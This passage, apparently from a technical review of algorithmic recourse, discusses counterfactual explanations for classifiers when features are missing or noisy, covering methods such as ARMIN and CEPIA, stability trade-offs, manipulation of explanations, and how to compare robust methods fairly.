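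Neither version depends on how many features are missing, so 100 completions may be adequate even when three are missing. The experiments support this for two missing features, since the quality of the advice hardly changed when Kanamori and colleagues raised *N* from 100 to 500 for logistic regression. These results concern only sampling error, and drawing more completions from the wrong distribution would only estimate the wrong probability more precisely.

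### What the experiments found

Kanamori and colleagues used five datasets on two kinds of credit risk, employee attrition, wine quality and student performance. They trained a logistic regression, a small neural network and a random forest of 50 trees, then deleted values from the records of people the classifier rejected. They measured the difficulty of a change in percentiles, so an increase that moves an applicant past half of the people ahead counts as equally difficult wherever the applicant starts.

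ARMIN was compared with two alternatives. The first fills in each missing value once, using the mean, nearest neighbours or MICE, and then computes advice as usual. The second is a worst-case method, adapted from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, that requires the action to work for all 100 completions. The adapted method can check every completion in turn, so it avoids the local maxima that weaken the original on neural networks.

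When values were missing completely at random, advice based on single imputation was valid much less often than advice from ARMIN or the worst-case method. Both of these had consistently high validity, but the worst-case actions always cost more. With two values missing, they cost 3.59 times as much as ARMIN's for logistic regression on the wine data.

Part of that gap comes from how the comparison defines the worst case. If the completions' scores follow a normal distribution, ρ = 0.75 requires allowing for a score 0.67 standard deviations below the average. The lowest of 100 draws is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, and the lowest of 500 about 3. The worst-case method therefore requires a larger change from the same applicant when the lender draws more completions. If the lender used outside knowledge to limit the missing value's range, the worst-case advice might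 be much less demanding.

One borrower in the credit data illustrates the differences. With the full record, the lowest-cost advice is to reduce the number of payments more than 90 days late by three, at a cost of 3.00. With income missing and the mean filled in, the advice is to use less of the available credit. That costs 2.75 and fails. The worst-case method recommends both changes, at a cost of 5.42, while ARMIN recovers the original advice. (Nobody can undo a late payment, so in practice this borrower would have to wait for the payments to drop off the record.)

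Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 on the same data increased both validity and cost, but validity hardly improved beyond 0.6. One likely reason is that ARMIN allows only certain sizes of change, so the change it recommends can be larger than ρ requires. If the second feature in the running example could rise only in whole steps, ρ = 0.5 would give an increase of 2 instead of 1.5, and the advice would work for three completions instead of two.

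The required changes grew sharply once ρ passed about 0.9, because the last few completions are the most extreme. The value of ρ needed for success also varied from person to person. Kanamori and colleagues provide an algorithm that traces the whole trade-off for one applicant. It solves the problem at the lowest possible ρ, sets ρ just above the share that the solution achieved, and solves again. In the running example, it would list increases of 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, with success rates of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

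Such a method is still needed even when the model accepts missing values directly. In the tests with XGBoost, missing values made the advice valid less often and less similar to the correct advice about which features to change and in which direction.

### When people have a reason to leave a field blank

Values that are missing completely at random are the easiest case. Kanamori and colleagues also tested two situations in which people hide their income for a reason, using logistic regression on one of the credit datasets. In the first, borrowers older than the median left the field blank, so whether income was missing depended on age, which was recorded. In the second, borrowers with incomes above the median left it blank, so the values were missing not at random. In both situations, single imputation again produced valid counterfactuals much less often, and the worst-case method again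 required larger changes than ARMIN.

The second test is easier than it seems. This classifier treats a higher income as favourable, so when rich borrowers hide their incomes, the recommended changes tend to be larger than necessary but usually work. Single imputation probably still failed often because a few very high incomes pull the average up, so many borrowers just above the median earn less than the average.

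The experiments did not include the more harmful case, in which *poorer* borrowers hide their incomes. Suppose the completions 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 represent applicants in general, but half of those who leave the field blank have a value below 1. At ρ = 0.75, ARMIN advises an increase of 2, which would fail for half of those who left the field blank, although the method estimates a failure rate of 25%.

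The tests were also favourable because Kanamori and colleagues deleted values only from the test records, so the imputation model could presumably learn from the incomes of both rich and poor people. A real lender's past records would have the same gaps as its new applications.

Golchian and Wright's simulations suggest that multiple imputation gives more reliable confidence intervals for explanations than single imputation does. They deleted up to 40% of the values from simulated data, including the training data, and computed 95% confidence intervals for three kinds of explanation. After single imputation, the intervals were usually too narrow and contained the correct value much less than 95% of the time. Multiple imputation came close to 95% in most cases. The intervals were sometimes less reliable when values were missing not at random. In that case, the intervals for partial dependence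 (the average effect of a feature on the prediction) became considerably worse for linear models under every imputation method.

A lender that suspects people of hiding unfavourable values could lower the filled-in values by various amounts and see how the advice changes. The lender cannot tell from the data which amount is right, but it would learn whether the choice affects the advice.

### Practical limits of ARMIN

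ARMIN is slow for complex models. The table gives average times in seconds for one applicant in the FICO credit data, which has 23 features.

| Model | Single imputation (MICE) | Worst case | ARMIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Neural network | 0.33 | 9.2 | 96 |
| Random forest | 0.48 | 2.5 | 230 |

Satisfying 75 completions takes longer than satisfying all 100 because the solver has to choose which ones to leave out. The worst-case method also starts with a single completion and adds others only when the current action fails for them, which usually takes about ten rounds. A four-minute wait may be acceptable for a loan decision, but not for someone trying out options on a website. The paper reports identical times for one, two and three missing features, so it is unclear how the number of missing features affects the running time.

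ARMIN must choose its recommended changes from a finite list, but the completions of missing features can take any value. A finer list allows smaller changes but gives the solver more options to search. Leofante and colleagues describe ARMIN more loosely as limited to discrete values. When they ran it on continuous data, its recourse validity was comparable to that of methods designed for robustness to model changes.

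The results also depend on the imputation model. The experiments used MICE with linear regression, which can misrepresent features with curved relationships or several common values. For most of the other methods that Leofante and colleagues tested, nearest-neighbour imputation led to valid advice more often than MICE did. But nearest-neighbour imputation produces only one estimate per missing value, so ARMIN would need a version that draws at random from the neighbours.

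Finally, no theorem connects ρ to the share of real applicants for whom the advice will work. Kanamori and colleagues list this as an open problem. Setting ρ to 0.75 means the advice works for 75% of the completions, but the share of real applicants it works for could be higher or lower.

### Letting the applicant choose from a list

People who leave a field blank on purpose often know the missing value. The 2023 version of the paper used this in a different method, CEPIA, which returns up to four recommended changes. Each comes with the range of missing values for which it is the smallest change that works. In the running example, CEPIA could recommend an increase of 1 to applicants whose first feature is at least 2, an increase of 1.5 to those between 1.5 and 2, and so on. The applicant at (1, 1) could then find the correct increase, 2, without revealing the missing value.

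CEPIA draws 100 completions of the missing values and computes the lowest-cost action for each. A greedy search then builds a small set of these actions, at each step adding the one that most reduces the average cost over all completions. The cost for each completion is that of the lowest-cost action in the set that works for that completion, or a large penalty if none does.

For a borrower with a hidden income of $3,000, the list included having one fewer late payment if income is between $553 and $5,831, and having four fewer credit lines if it is between $8,227 and $10,750. The first action is the best one for this borrower, and the second would have failed. The ranges are estimates from the sampled completions, and no action in the published example covers an income of $7,000.

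In the test with older borrowers, where single imputation succeeded 47.3% of the time, the 2023 version reports 100% for both CEPIA and the worst-case method, with CEPIA requiring smaller changes. But the list in the example contains an action that fails, so the score must count a list as valid if *any* of its actions works. This is fair for people who know their income and can pick the right action. Someone who doesn't know the missing value may pick the wrong one, so ARMIN's single recommendation is more useful to them.

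The list can also show which missing value is worth measuring. In a diabetes dataset with real gaps, one patient had no measurements of skin thickness or insulin. CEPIA's three recommendations applied to different ranges of skin thickness but to almost the same range of insulin. Measuring skin thickness would therefore help more than measuring insulin to determine which recommendation was right.

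### Asking for more information

Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026), in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, turn this idea into a method for choosing which features to ask for. It starts with a few basic facts and requests more based on how many new recommendations they might make possible per unit of cost. It considers only features in the outcome's Markov blanket, a set that, once known, leaves the other features with nothing to add about the outcome.

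In one example from census data, no available change would move a person into the high-income class until the method obtained their type of employer. Changing their education from high school to a bachelor's degree then did so. On average, the method acquired 3 of the 13 census features, while three existing acquisition methods acquired about 8. On hospital data, it acquired 10 of 39, against about 29. The comparison favours the new method because the new method is designed to stop at the Markov blanket, and the researchers estimated the acquisition costs themselves. On the credit data that Kanamori and colleagues used for hidden incomes, the method found almost no changes to recommend.

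The paper also offers a way to certify advice based on partial information. It uses classifiers that accept incomplete inputs, along with a set of complete records held out from training. For each record, the procedure reveals features one at a time until the classifier's uncertainty falls below a threshold, then computes the advice. It counts a failure if either the prediction or the advice no longer holds once all the features are known. The procedure then chooses the highest threshold that, with 95% confidence, limits failures to at most 20% of people.

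The number of records this takes depends on how close the observed failure rate is to the limit. The simpler of the paper's two formulas gives, for a 20% limit, about 150 records if the advice fails for 10% of them, 600 if it fails for 15%, and 15,000 if it fails for 19%. In the experiments, many combinations of model and search method met the limit before acquiring every feature. Some could not meet it with any number of records because their failure rate was above 20%.

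Galwaduge and Samarabandu point out that the guarantee applies to the population, not to each individual. People with unusual records could fail far more often than 20% of the time, as long as others fail less.

A lender could use the same approach to choose ARMIN's ρ by deleting values from complete records, running ARMIN at several settings of ρ, and keeping the lowest one whose failure rate is reliably below the limit. Neither paper tries this. The test would show how ρ relates to real validity only if the deleted values resemble those that applicants leave out. That is a reasonable assumption when the lender decides which questions to skip. If applicants decide, the lender would need to obtain the true values from some of the people who left the field blank.

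## Should people with nearly the same features get the same explanation?

Advice can be valid but unstable, meaning that people with nearly the same features receive very different explanations. A classifier with a single feature can illustrate both how this happens and the drawbacks of preventing it.

Suppose a classifier uses one feature and accepts applicants whose value is at least 1 or at most −1. The smallest change that gets an applicant at 0.01 accepted is an increase to 1, while for an applicant at −0.01 it is a decrease to −1. Their counterfactual points are 2 apart, although the applicants themselves are only 0.02 apart.

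*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) describes an example inspired by van Erven's attempts to get a Dutch travel card. A website rejects a profile picture if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. When the two are almost equally bright, the user can darken or lighten the background, and a tiny difference in the picture determines which is easier.

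Adding a margin does not make the two pieces of advice more similar. If the method aims at 1.5 and −1.5, each piece of advice works despite an error of up to 0.5 in the recorded value, but the counterfactual points are now 3 apart. Sending everyone to 1 would be perfectly stable, but an applicant at −0.99 would then have to move 1.99 instead of 0.01.

### Why stability, validity and low cost conflict

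If similar applicants get similar counterfactual points, the recommended point has to change continuously as the applicant's value goes from −1 to 1. It can't switch from points at or below −1 to points at or above 1 without passing through the values in between, all of which the classifier rejects. A method that is both stable and valid must therefore send everyone to the same side, so an applicant near the other side has to move almost 2, although nobody needs to move more than 1 to be accepted.

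Fokkema and colleagues prove a more general result about attribution methods, which give each feature a weight. A counterfactual explanation is a special case in which each weight is the recommended change to that feature. The theorem requires only that the weights point in a direction in which the person can reach the desired outcome within some limit on effort, even if the size of the change is wrong. For any such limit, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can meet this requirement for everyone and also change continuously with the input.

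The proof follows the one-feature example. The weight has to be negative near −1 and positive near 1. If it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between, and a weight of zero gives that person no direction. The conflict arises in this example if people can move at least 1 but less than 2. A weight of zero does applicants in the middle no harm if they can move less than 1, because they cannot get accepted anyway. If people can move 2 or more, everyone can reach either side, so the method can send them all the same way.

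The theorem shows only that some models cause the conflict. If the accepted region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted points stays inside it, and people can change every feature freely, the closest accepted point by straight-line distance is unique and changes continuously with the applicant's features. The two-feature classifier that accepts sums of at least 4 has a convex accepted region. If the applicant's first feature rises from 1 to 1.1, the closest point moves only from (2, 2) to (2.05, 1.95).

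Few complex models have a convex accepted region, and even adding a squared feature to a linear model can cause the conflict. The conflict can also occur when the accepted region is in one piece. If a classifier accepts everything outside a circle, people on opposite sides of the centre have their closest accepted points in opposite directions. A continuous rule would again have to send somebody near the edge almost all the way across the circle.

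Exact ties are rare. In the one-feature example, only an applicant at exactly 0 has two equally close options. But Fokkema and colleagues point out that everyone near a tie has a possible neighbour who would get very different advice, and that in extreme cases every possible input is near a tie.

"Robust" in the paper's title refers to continuity, so the theorem does not rule out advice that works when the features are uncertain. In the one-feature example, telling the applicant recorded at 0.01 to increase the value by 1.49 works for every true value within 0.5 of the recorded value.

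### When the search causes the difference

The differences so far come from the shape of the accepted region, and they affect the direction people should move much more than the distance. Leofante and Potyka (2023) prove in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* that if a classifier puts two people in the same class, the distances to their closest counterfactuals differ by at most the distance between the two people. This holds for any distance measure that is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, as long as both people can make the same changes. The applicants at 0.01 and −0.01 both have to move exactly 0.99. If two similar people are told to move very different distances, the search must have missed a closer point for at least one of them.

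Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) that a dishonest model owner could exploit such misses. Gradient search can end in different local minima when it starts from slightly different points. The owner trains a neural network and a small, fixed change to the features together. The training aims for accurate predictions, equal average recourse costs for two groups, and a much lower cost for one of them when the search starts from the changed features. An auditor who runs the search on the real features finds similar costs for both groups, but the owner can secretly add the change for members of the favoured group to give them advice that is easier to follow.

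Slack and colleagues tested this on data about violent crime in US communities, where the desired outcome was a prediction of low risk. The protected group was majority-Black communities. The table shows the average size of the change that each search method's advice required.

| Search method | Protected group | Other group | Other group, with the change added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 |
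| Sparse version of the same method | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 |
| Search guided by typical accepted cases | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 |

For the method of Wachter and colleagues, the change to the input added up to only 0.8 standard deviations across all 99 features, yet the resulting advice required one-twentieth as much change. The manipulated models were 78% to 81% accurate, compared with 81% for an ordinary model. An auditor might have noticed the gap between the groups under DiCE, but probably not under the other methods. The manipulation was less effective on German credit data, where the search could change only seven features.

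Slack and colleagues measured all these distances from the real features, so the close counterfactuals were available to the other group all along. An exact search would have found counterfactuals at least as close, but the network, with four layers of 200 units, was probably too large to search exactly.

They suggest starting the search from a randomly perturbed input, letting the search change fewer features, or using a smaller model. When the search started from a perturbed input, the owner could shrink the changes the advice required by a factor of only 1.2, and the manipulated model's accuracy fell to 75%. Using a quarter as many parameters also weakened the manipulation, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

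### How much do explanations vary?

Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, define local instability as the average distance between a person's counterfactual point and the one that the method returns after random noise has altered their features. The model stays the same throughout, so this does not include variation caused by noisy training data. For a linear classifier with *n* features and independent normal noise of variance σ² on each, the average squared distance between the closest counterfactuals is

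σ²(*n* − 1).

Noise that moves the person straight towards or away from the boundary doesn't change the closest point on it. Noise in the other *n* − 1 directions moves the closest point by the same amount as it moves the person.

Artelt and colleagues call this growth with the number of features a "curse of dimensionality". But the average squared size of the noise is σ²*n*, so the counterfactual points are still closer together, on average, than the inputs are. The growth occurs because the same noise on each feature makes the two inputs less similar when there are more features. In the one-feature example, by contrast, two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still have counterfactual points 2 apart.

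Artelt and colleagues also compared the closest counterfactuals with plausible ones, which had to lie where the estimated density of the desired class was high enough. Plausible counterfactuals varied less in all nine combinations of three classifier types and three datasets. The median distance between the original and the new counterfactual was 74% to 83% smaller on wine data, 9% to 14% smaller on handwritten digits, and only 4% to 8% smaller on breast cancer data.

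Plausible counterfactuals also varied less when the researchers set up to half of the features to zero, which resembles a very crude form of imputation. This test measured how far the counterfactual points moved, not whether advice computed from the altered input would work for the original person.

Plausible counterfactuals probably vary less between similar people because the method has fewer points to choose from. This restriction also means they can never be closer to the person than the closest counterfactual, so more stable advice may require more effort from the applicant. But requiring plausibility can also make the explanations for similar people differ more. If most accepted people in the one-feature example have values near 2 or −2, the applicants at 0.01 and −0.01 would be directed to points about 4 apart.

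### Offering more than one option

Leofante and Potyka show that closest counterfactuals can violate the stability formula *d*(*x*₁', *x*₂') ≤ *k* · *d*(*x*₁, *x*₂) for every constant *k*. Suppose the classifier rejects everyone inside a ball of radius *r*. Two people on exactly opposite sides of the centre have closest counterfactuals 2*r* apart, however close they are to each other, so the formula fails when the distance between them is less than 2*r*/*k*.

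Their remedy is to return several counterfactuals. In the theoretical version, the method returns every counterfactual that is at most ε farther away than the closest one. If two people in the same class are less than ε/2 apart, each person's closest counterfactual is then also on the other's list. Moving from one person to the other increases the distance to the first person's closest counterfactual by less than ε/2 and reduces the smallest possible distance by less than ε/2, so that counterfactual stays within the tolerance.

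With ε = 0.1, the applicant at 0.01 can choose any value from 1 to 1.10 or from −1.08 to −1. The applicant at −0.01 can choose from 1 to 1.08 or from −1.10 to −1. Both can choose 1 or −1. A small difference in features can still remove an option near the cut-off. For example, an applicant at 0.05 can choose −1, but one at 0.06 can't.

With continuous features, the full list is infinite. Leofante and Potyka therefore use an approximation:

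1. Find the training examples that the classifier puts in the other class, and sort them by distance from the person.
2. Keep the closest ones, for example the nearest 50 or 1,000.
3. Go through these in order, and keep an example only if its direction from the person differs enough from those already on the list.
4. Search along the line between the person and each remaining example for the point where the class changes.

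They compared this method with DiCE on five datasets, with at most five options per person. After adding noise to each input, they matched every option on the old list with the nearest one on the new list, and vice versa, and recorded the largest gap in each direction. On diabetes data, these gaps averaged 0.51 for their method and 0.66 for DiCE. On data about the popularity of news articles, they averaged 1.94 and 2.59. Each run of their method took 0.02 seconds on the diabetes data and 0.3 seconds on the news data, while DiCE took 73 and 339 seconds.

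The results varied widely between people, and the theoretical guarantee does not cover the shortened list. The comparison also did not include a second DiCE run on the unchanged input, so some of the variation in DiCE's options may come from randomness in its search.

*Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed targets to keep explanations stable. The method moves a feature that is outside its normal range to the nearest end of that range, so patients with a body mass index of 39 and 40 would both get a target of 24.9. It looks for the smallest sets of features whose correction is enough to change the prediction, and offers each set as an option. It works best in fields such as medicine, where normal ranges exist and abnormal values are a likely cause of the unwanted prediction.

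Like any counterfactual point, a stable option can still fail if the method converts it into an amount to add to a feature value that was recorded incorrectly.

### Is stability worth having?

One argument for stability is fairness. Artelt and colleagues consider stability essentially the same as individual fairness, the principle of treating similar people similarly. They imagine two applicants with similar finances, where one needs a small increase in income and the other needs a large increase and several other changes.

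But Jiang and colleagues note that fairness in recourse means similar costs for similar people, while stability means similar counterfactual points. In the one-feature example, the closest counterfactuals give the applicants at 0.01 and −0.01 opposite advice at equal cost. Advising everyone to move to 1 is stable, but it costs an applicant at 0.99 just 0.01 and an applicant at −0.99 almost 200 times as much. The unfairness that Artelt and colleagues describe is mainly a reason to search more thoroughly, because exact search gives similar people similar costs.

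However, people may not find two changes equally difficult even if a method assigns them the same cost. Wang and colleagues describe one applicant who needs a slightly higher salary and a similar applicant who needs a degree and a better job. If a method rates these changes as equally difficult, its cost measure is probably wrong. Giving both applicants the same advice would hide that mistake without correcting it.

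Stability can also help people trust the advice. Wang and colleagues worry about someone who works towards one recommendation, asks again and receives a different one, which makes their earlier effort useless. With exact search and straight-line distance, the recommendation won't change for a person who moves directly towards the closest point, because that point remains the closest. It can change if they progress faster in some features than in others, have a setback, or use a method that searches randomly.

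But an explanation that never changes can hide something true about the model. *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) argues that explanations should be stable to the extent that we want them to reflect real patterns in the world. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a study of how climate change affects sea turtles may need explanations that respond to small changes in temperature. In the one-feature example, the change of direction at 0 correctly shows which counterfactual is nearer, and always recommending 1 would hide the other one.

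For people seeking recourse, Fokkema and colleagues are right to treat stability as secondary to advice that works. A list of both ways to get approved is more stable and more informative than a single answer. A single answer that changes abruptly does little harm when the error in the features is small, because going to the wrong side adds at most twice the error to the distance. An applicant at −0.01 whose record shows 0.01 would have to move 1.01 to reach 1, instead of 0.99 to reach −1. With a missing value, the error can be much larger. If an applicant at −0.9 leaves the field blank and the lender fills in 0.1, the lender would send them to 1, a distance of 1.9, when moving 0.1 to −1 would have been enough.

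## How can robust and non-robust methods be compared fairly?

Advice from robust methods usually works more often than advice from non-robust ones, but it requires people to do more. A fair comparison therefore has to measure both, along with whether the advice leads to realistic feature values, how many people receive any advice, and how long the computation takes.

### Testing advice on the true features

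The most important measure is recourse validity. Researchers can test it by deleting or altering values in complete records, generating actions from the damaged records, and applying those actions to the originals. Every method should get the same damaged records and imputed values, because otherwise a difference in imputation can look like a difference between methods.

Leofante and colleagues set the desired class to the opposite of the classifier's prediction on the *complete* record. If imputation turns a rejection into an acceptance, the method may recommend no change. This is a failure because the complete record is still rejected, and a score that leaves out such applicants would be too high.

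Counterfactual validity is also worth reporting because it separates search failures, where the counterfactual point itself is invalid, from failures caused by error in the input, where the point is valid but the action isn't.

### Two measures of cost

Cost can mean the size of the action, δ, or the distance from the person's true features to the counterfactual point. The two are equal when the method has the true features, but not when it has to impute a value. In the running example, the lender fills in 2 for the first feature of the applicant at (1, 1) and recommends moving from (2, 1) to (2, 2). The action has size 1, but the counterfactual point is an ℓ1 distance of 2 from (1, 1).

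The distance from the true features to the counterfactual point can also be smaller than the recommended change. If the lender fills in 0 for the first feature and recommends raising it by 3, the counterfactual point is (3, 1). This point is 2 away from the true features, but the applicant has to make a change of 3.

Leofante and colleagues measure distance from the true features, because the effort recourse takes depends on the person's actual situation. This is the right measure if the advice gives a target for every feature, since the person then moves to the counterfactual point. If the advice gives amounts to add, the person never reaches that point, and the size of the action is a better measure of effort. Distance from the true features would then include imputation error as well as effort. In the first example, even advice to do nothing would score 1, the distance from (1, 1) to (2,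 1).

Average cost can also make a method that often fails look better than it is, because changes that are too small to succeed have low costs. Researchers should therefore compare costs for the same people and report the cost of successful actions separately.

Neither distance fully captures how hard a change is. In a user study from *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), one participant ruled out any credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments. Another could not raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. A distance weighted by each person's priorities matched their choices closely, but the search has to include such limits as constraints.

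### Plausibility and the Local Outlier Factor

A method could achieve high validity by sending people to combinations of features that nobody has. A common check is the Local Outlier Factor (LOF), which Markus Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000. It compares how crowded the data are around a point with how crowded they are around the point's nearest neighbours:

LOF = average density around the neighbours / density around the point.

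Density here is the inverse of the average distance to the nearest neighbours. The full definition rounds very short distances up so that near-duplicates don't distort the result. Suppose the records closest to a counterfactual point are typically 0.1 from their own neighbours, while the point is 0.3 from them. The density around the point is a third of the density around those records, so its LOF is 3. A value near 1 means the point fits in with its surroundings. Leofante and colleagues report the negative of this number, so −1 indicates a typical point and −3 an unusual one.

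The comparison is local because some realistic people have few neighbours. High earners, for example, may be far apart in the data, so a fixed distance limit would class many of them as implausible.

Under feature uncertainty, the LOF of the counterfactual point has the same weakness as the distance to it. The applicant in the running example ends at (1, 2), not (2, 2), so a high plausibility score for (2, 2) is weak evidence that (1, 2) is plausible. In an experiment, researchers can calculate the LOF of both points.

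### Coverage and computing time

Suppose 100 people ask for advice. Method A gives advice to 60 of them, and it works for 57. Method B gives advice to all 100, and it works for 80. If a paper reports only the share of advice that works, A looks better, at 95% to 80%, even though B helps 23 more people.

A may have produced advice only for the easy cases. B failed for 20 people, so it succeeded for at least 40 of the 60 people who got advice from A, and possibly for all of them. Only comparing both methods on those 60 people would show which one gives them better advice.

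Declining to give advice can still be sensible if failure is harmful. A gives bad advice to 3 people and B to 20. If receiving no advice counts as zero, A is better when a failure does more than about 1.35 times as much harm as a success does good. A paper should therefore report successes, failures and unanswered requests separately.

Computing time affects coverage, because a method that reaches its time limit may return nothing. Average times can also obscure preparation time. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) reports that a method called RNCE took 0.26 seconds per request on average, but the median was 0.0007 seconds. RNCE builds a list of candidates during the first request for each model and reuses it afterwards. BetaRCE took about 0.02 seconds per request, excluding the time to train the 32 additional models it needs.

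### Comparing methods at equal cost

A method may have a higher success rate only because it requires larger changes. Researchers can check this by running each method at several settings and comparing success rates at the same average size of change. They should include a simple baseline, such as a non-robust method that has to go further past the decision boundary.

Suppose half of a lender's applicants have a complete record of (2, 1). The other half left the first feature blank. Its true value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4, and the lender fills in 2. Only the second feature can change.

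| Method | Increase, complete records | Increase, blank field | Average increase | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Smallest change plus a margin of 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 81% |
| ARMIN, ρ = 0.75 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 88% |

ARMIN beats the smallest change by 12.5 percentage points. Half of this gain comes from requiring larger changes, and the other half comes from requiring them only of applicants whose features are uncertain. Without the middle row, readers would credit ARMIN with the whole gain.

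The non-robust baseline needs tuning too. Leofante and colleagues found that Wachter and colleagues' gradient search gave valid recourse more often when it had to cross the decision boundary by a wider margin. Larger search steps had a similar effect, probably because they carried the search further past the boundary before it stopped. A non-robust method's default step size can therefore make it look worse than it is. In one test, however, validity stayed at about 80% despite the margin, even when the search ignored the cost of recourse.

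### A common test for changes to the model

Kostrzewa and Zięba ran a comparison of this kind for robustness to model changes. Earlier papers had each used different changes, so their scores can't be compared. For example, the ROAR paper used models retrained on data from another time or place, while the APΔS paper used a single model retrained on additional data.

The new study used data on breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and home-equity credit. For each dataset, the researchers trained five neural networks and selected up to 250 inputs that each network classed unfavourably. Every method then produced one counterfactual point per input. The researchers tested these points on 200 altered versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change:

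- a new random starting point for training
- resampled training data
- deleted records
- added records
- flipped labels
- different training settings
- a different network architecture
- small random changes to the network's parameters

They did not use any of the altered networks to generate counterfactuals or tune the methods.

The table gives the results for wine quality, averaged over all eight kinds of change. The last column is the average change per feature, scaled by how much each feature typically varies.

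| Method | What it allows for | Valid on the current model | Of those, still valid after a change | Share of all requests that succeed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APΔS | A sample of small parameter changes | 100% | 95.7% | 95.5% | 0.24 |
| Wachter and colleagues | Nothing | 100% | 60.2% | 60.2% | 0.31 |
| RBR | Shifts in the data | 99.0% | 76.5% | 75.7% | 0.33 |
| ROAR | Changes to a linear approximation of the model | 72.8% | 93.1% | 67.8% | 0.41 |
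| BetaRCE | Retraining, using 32 sample models | 100% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 0.53 |
| Nearest training example | Nothing | 100% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 0.72 |
| RobX, balanced | Noise around the counterfactual point | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.80 |
| RNCE | All parameter changes within a small range | 100% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 0.86 |
| RobX, strict | Noise around the counterfactual point | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.30 |

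More than a quarter of ROAR's counterfactuals are invalid even on the current model, and counting these as failures puts it below simply returning the nearest training example. ROAR seems close to the best methods when the comparison measures only how many valid counterfactuals survive a change. On the breast cancer data, APΔS timed out and returned nothing for 9.6% of inputs.

The comparison also depends on distance. The strict version of RobX requires 62% more change than the balanced version and gains a tenth of a percentage point in robustness. A larger distance doesn't guarantee robustness, since BetaRCE's counterfactuals are closer than the nearest training examples and survive far more often. The study has no baseline with an adjustable margin, so it can't show how much of each robust method's advantage a margin alone would provide.

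The ranking also depends on the kind of change. On the breast cancer data, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals survived small parameter changes, but only 11% survived retraining from a new starting point. Small parameter changes altered 0.95% of the networks' predictions on average, while resampling the training data altered 4.9%. A guarantee against small parameter changes therefore covers the mildest of the eight kinds of change. RobX was the most consistent, with at least 99.4% of its counterfactuals surviving every kind of change on every dataset.

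### What a common test for uncertain features would need

No equivalent comparison exists for feature uncertainty. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (2025) tests four methods under the same normally distributed noise on one dataset of heartbeat recordings. At a noise level of 0.4, fewer than 40% of the counterfactuals from two of the methods stayed valid, while more than 65% of the original recordings kept their class. This common test covers only one kind of error. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* compares several kinds of noise, all of which arise when people carry out the advice.

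A broader test would include values missing for different reasons, random measurement error, consistent overstatement, and changes after the person receives the advice. It would also distinguish errors in the features a person should change from errors in those they should keep. A missing or wrong value affects the advice itself, so each method would have to compute new advice for every record with such a value. Researchers therefore could not simply reuse the design for model changes, which keeps the counterfactual fixed while the model varies.

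The test would also need a measure of how severe each kind of error is. Kostrzewa and Zięba use the share of predictions that change, but this works poorly for errors in features. As discussed under missing values, imputation can leave every prediction correct and still produce advice that fails half the time. A better measure would compare how far the error moves the classifier's score with how far the person's score is from the threshold.

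RobX would be an interesting candidate for such a test because it checks each counterfactual point by adding noise to the features. The study of model changes used noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1, on features scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Mean imputation typically produces errors ten times as large.

### Noise in the training data

In *The Impact of Machine Learning Uncertainty on the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Christodoulou and Sun (2026) generated about 100,000 counterfactuals to measure how explanations change as models become less accurate. They made copies of six synthetic and three real datasets, added increasing amounts of normally distributed noise to the features, and flipped some of the labels. They used up to ten noise levels above the baseline for the synthetic data, five for German credit data and eight for census data. They trained up to four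 types of classifier on each copy, then compared the explanations with those from the least noisy copy.

This varies the data and the resulting model, but does not test what happens when an applicant's own features are wrong. It also measures how much explanations change rather than whether the advice works.

The main finding is that a small loss of accuracy can come with a large shift in explanations. For random forests on the census data, accuracy fell from 83% to 80%, while the median shift in one method's counterfactuals rose from 36 to 46, an increase of 28% (the paper gives 22%). No combination of classifier and explanation method was consistently the most stable.

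Comparing the percentages exaggerates the contrast. About 76% of people in the census data have low incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be about 76% accurate. The random forest's fall from 83% to 80% therefore removes over 40% of its advantage over that model.

Some of the variation also comes from the search. The researchers had to run DiCE with a random search, and in one example it gave the same 28-year-old four different counterfactuals as noise increased, with capital gains from about $41,000 to $82,000 and ages from 19 to 61. On the simplest synthetic dataset, DiCE's explanations for logistic regression had a median relative shift of 0.82 at the low noise level, while exact search had a shift of zero on the same type of model. Running DiCE twice on the same model would show how much of the variation is due to noise.

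### RobustX

In their 2024 survey, Jiang and colleagues found that most papers compared their method with at most two other robust methods, and they called for standard software. *RobustX* (Jiang, Marzari and colleagues, 2025) provides an open-source Python library with nine robust methods and four non-robust ones. Users can add their own models, datasets, methods and measures. According to the library's documentation, methods based on integer programming need the Gurobi solver, which is free for academic use.

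The library measures validity, distance and several kinds of robustness: to retraining, to small parameter changes, to the choice among similar models, and to small changes in the input (stability). None of the listed measures deletes feature values and tests the advice on the original record, so Leofante and colleagues, who took most of their methods from the library, had to set up that test themselves.

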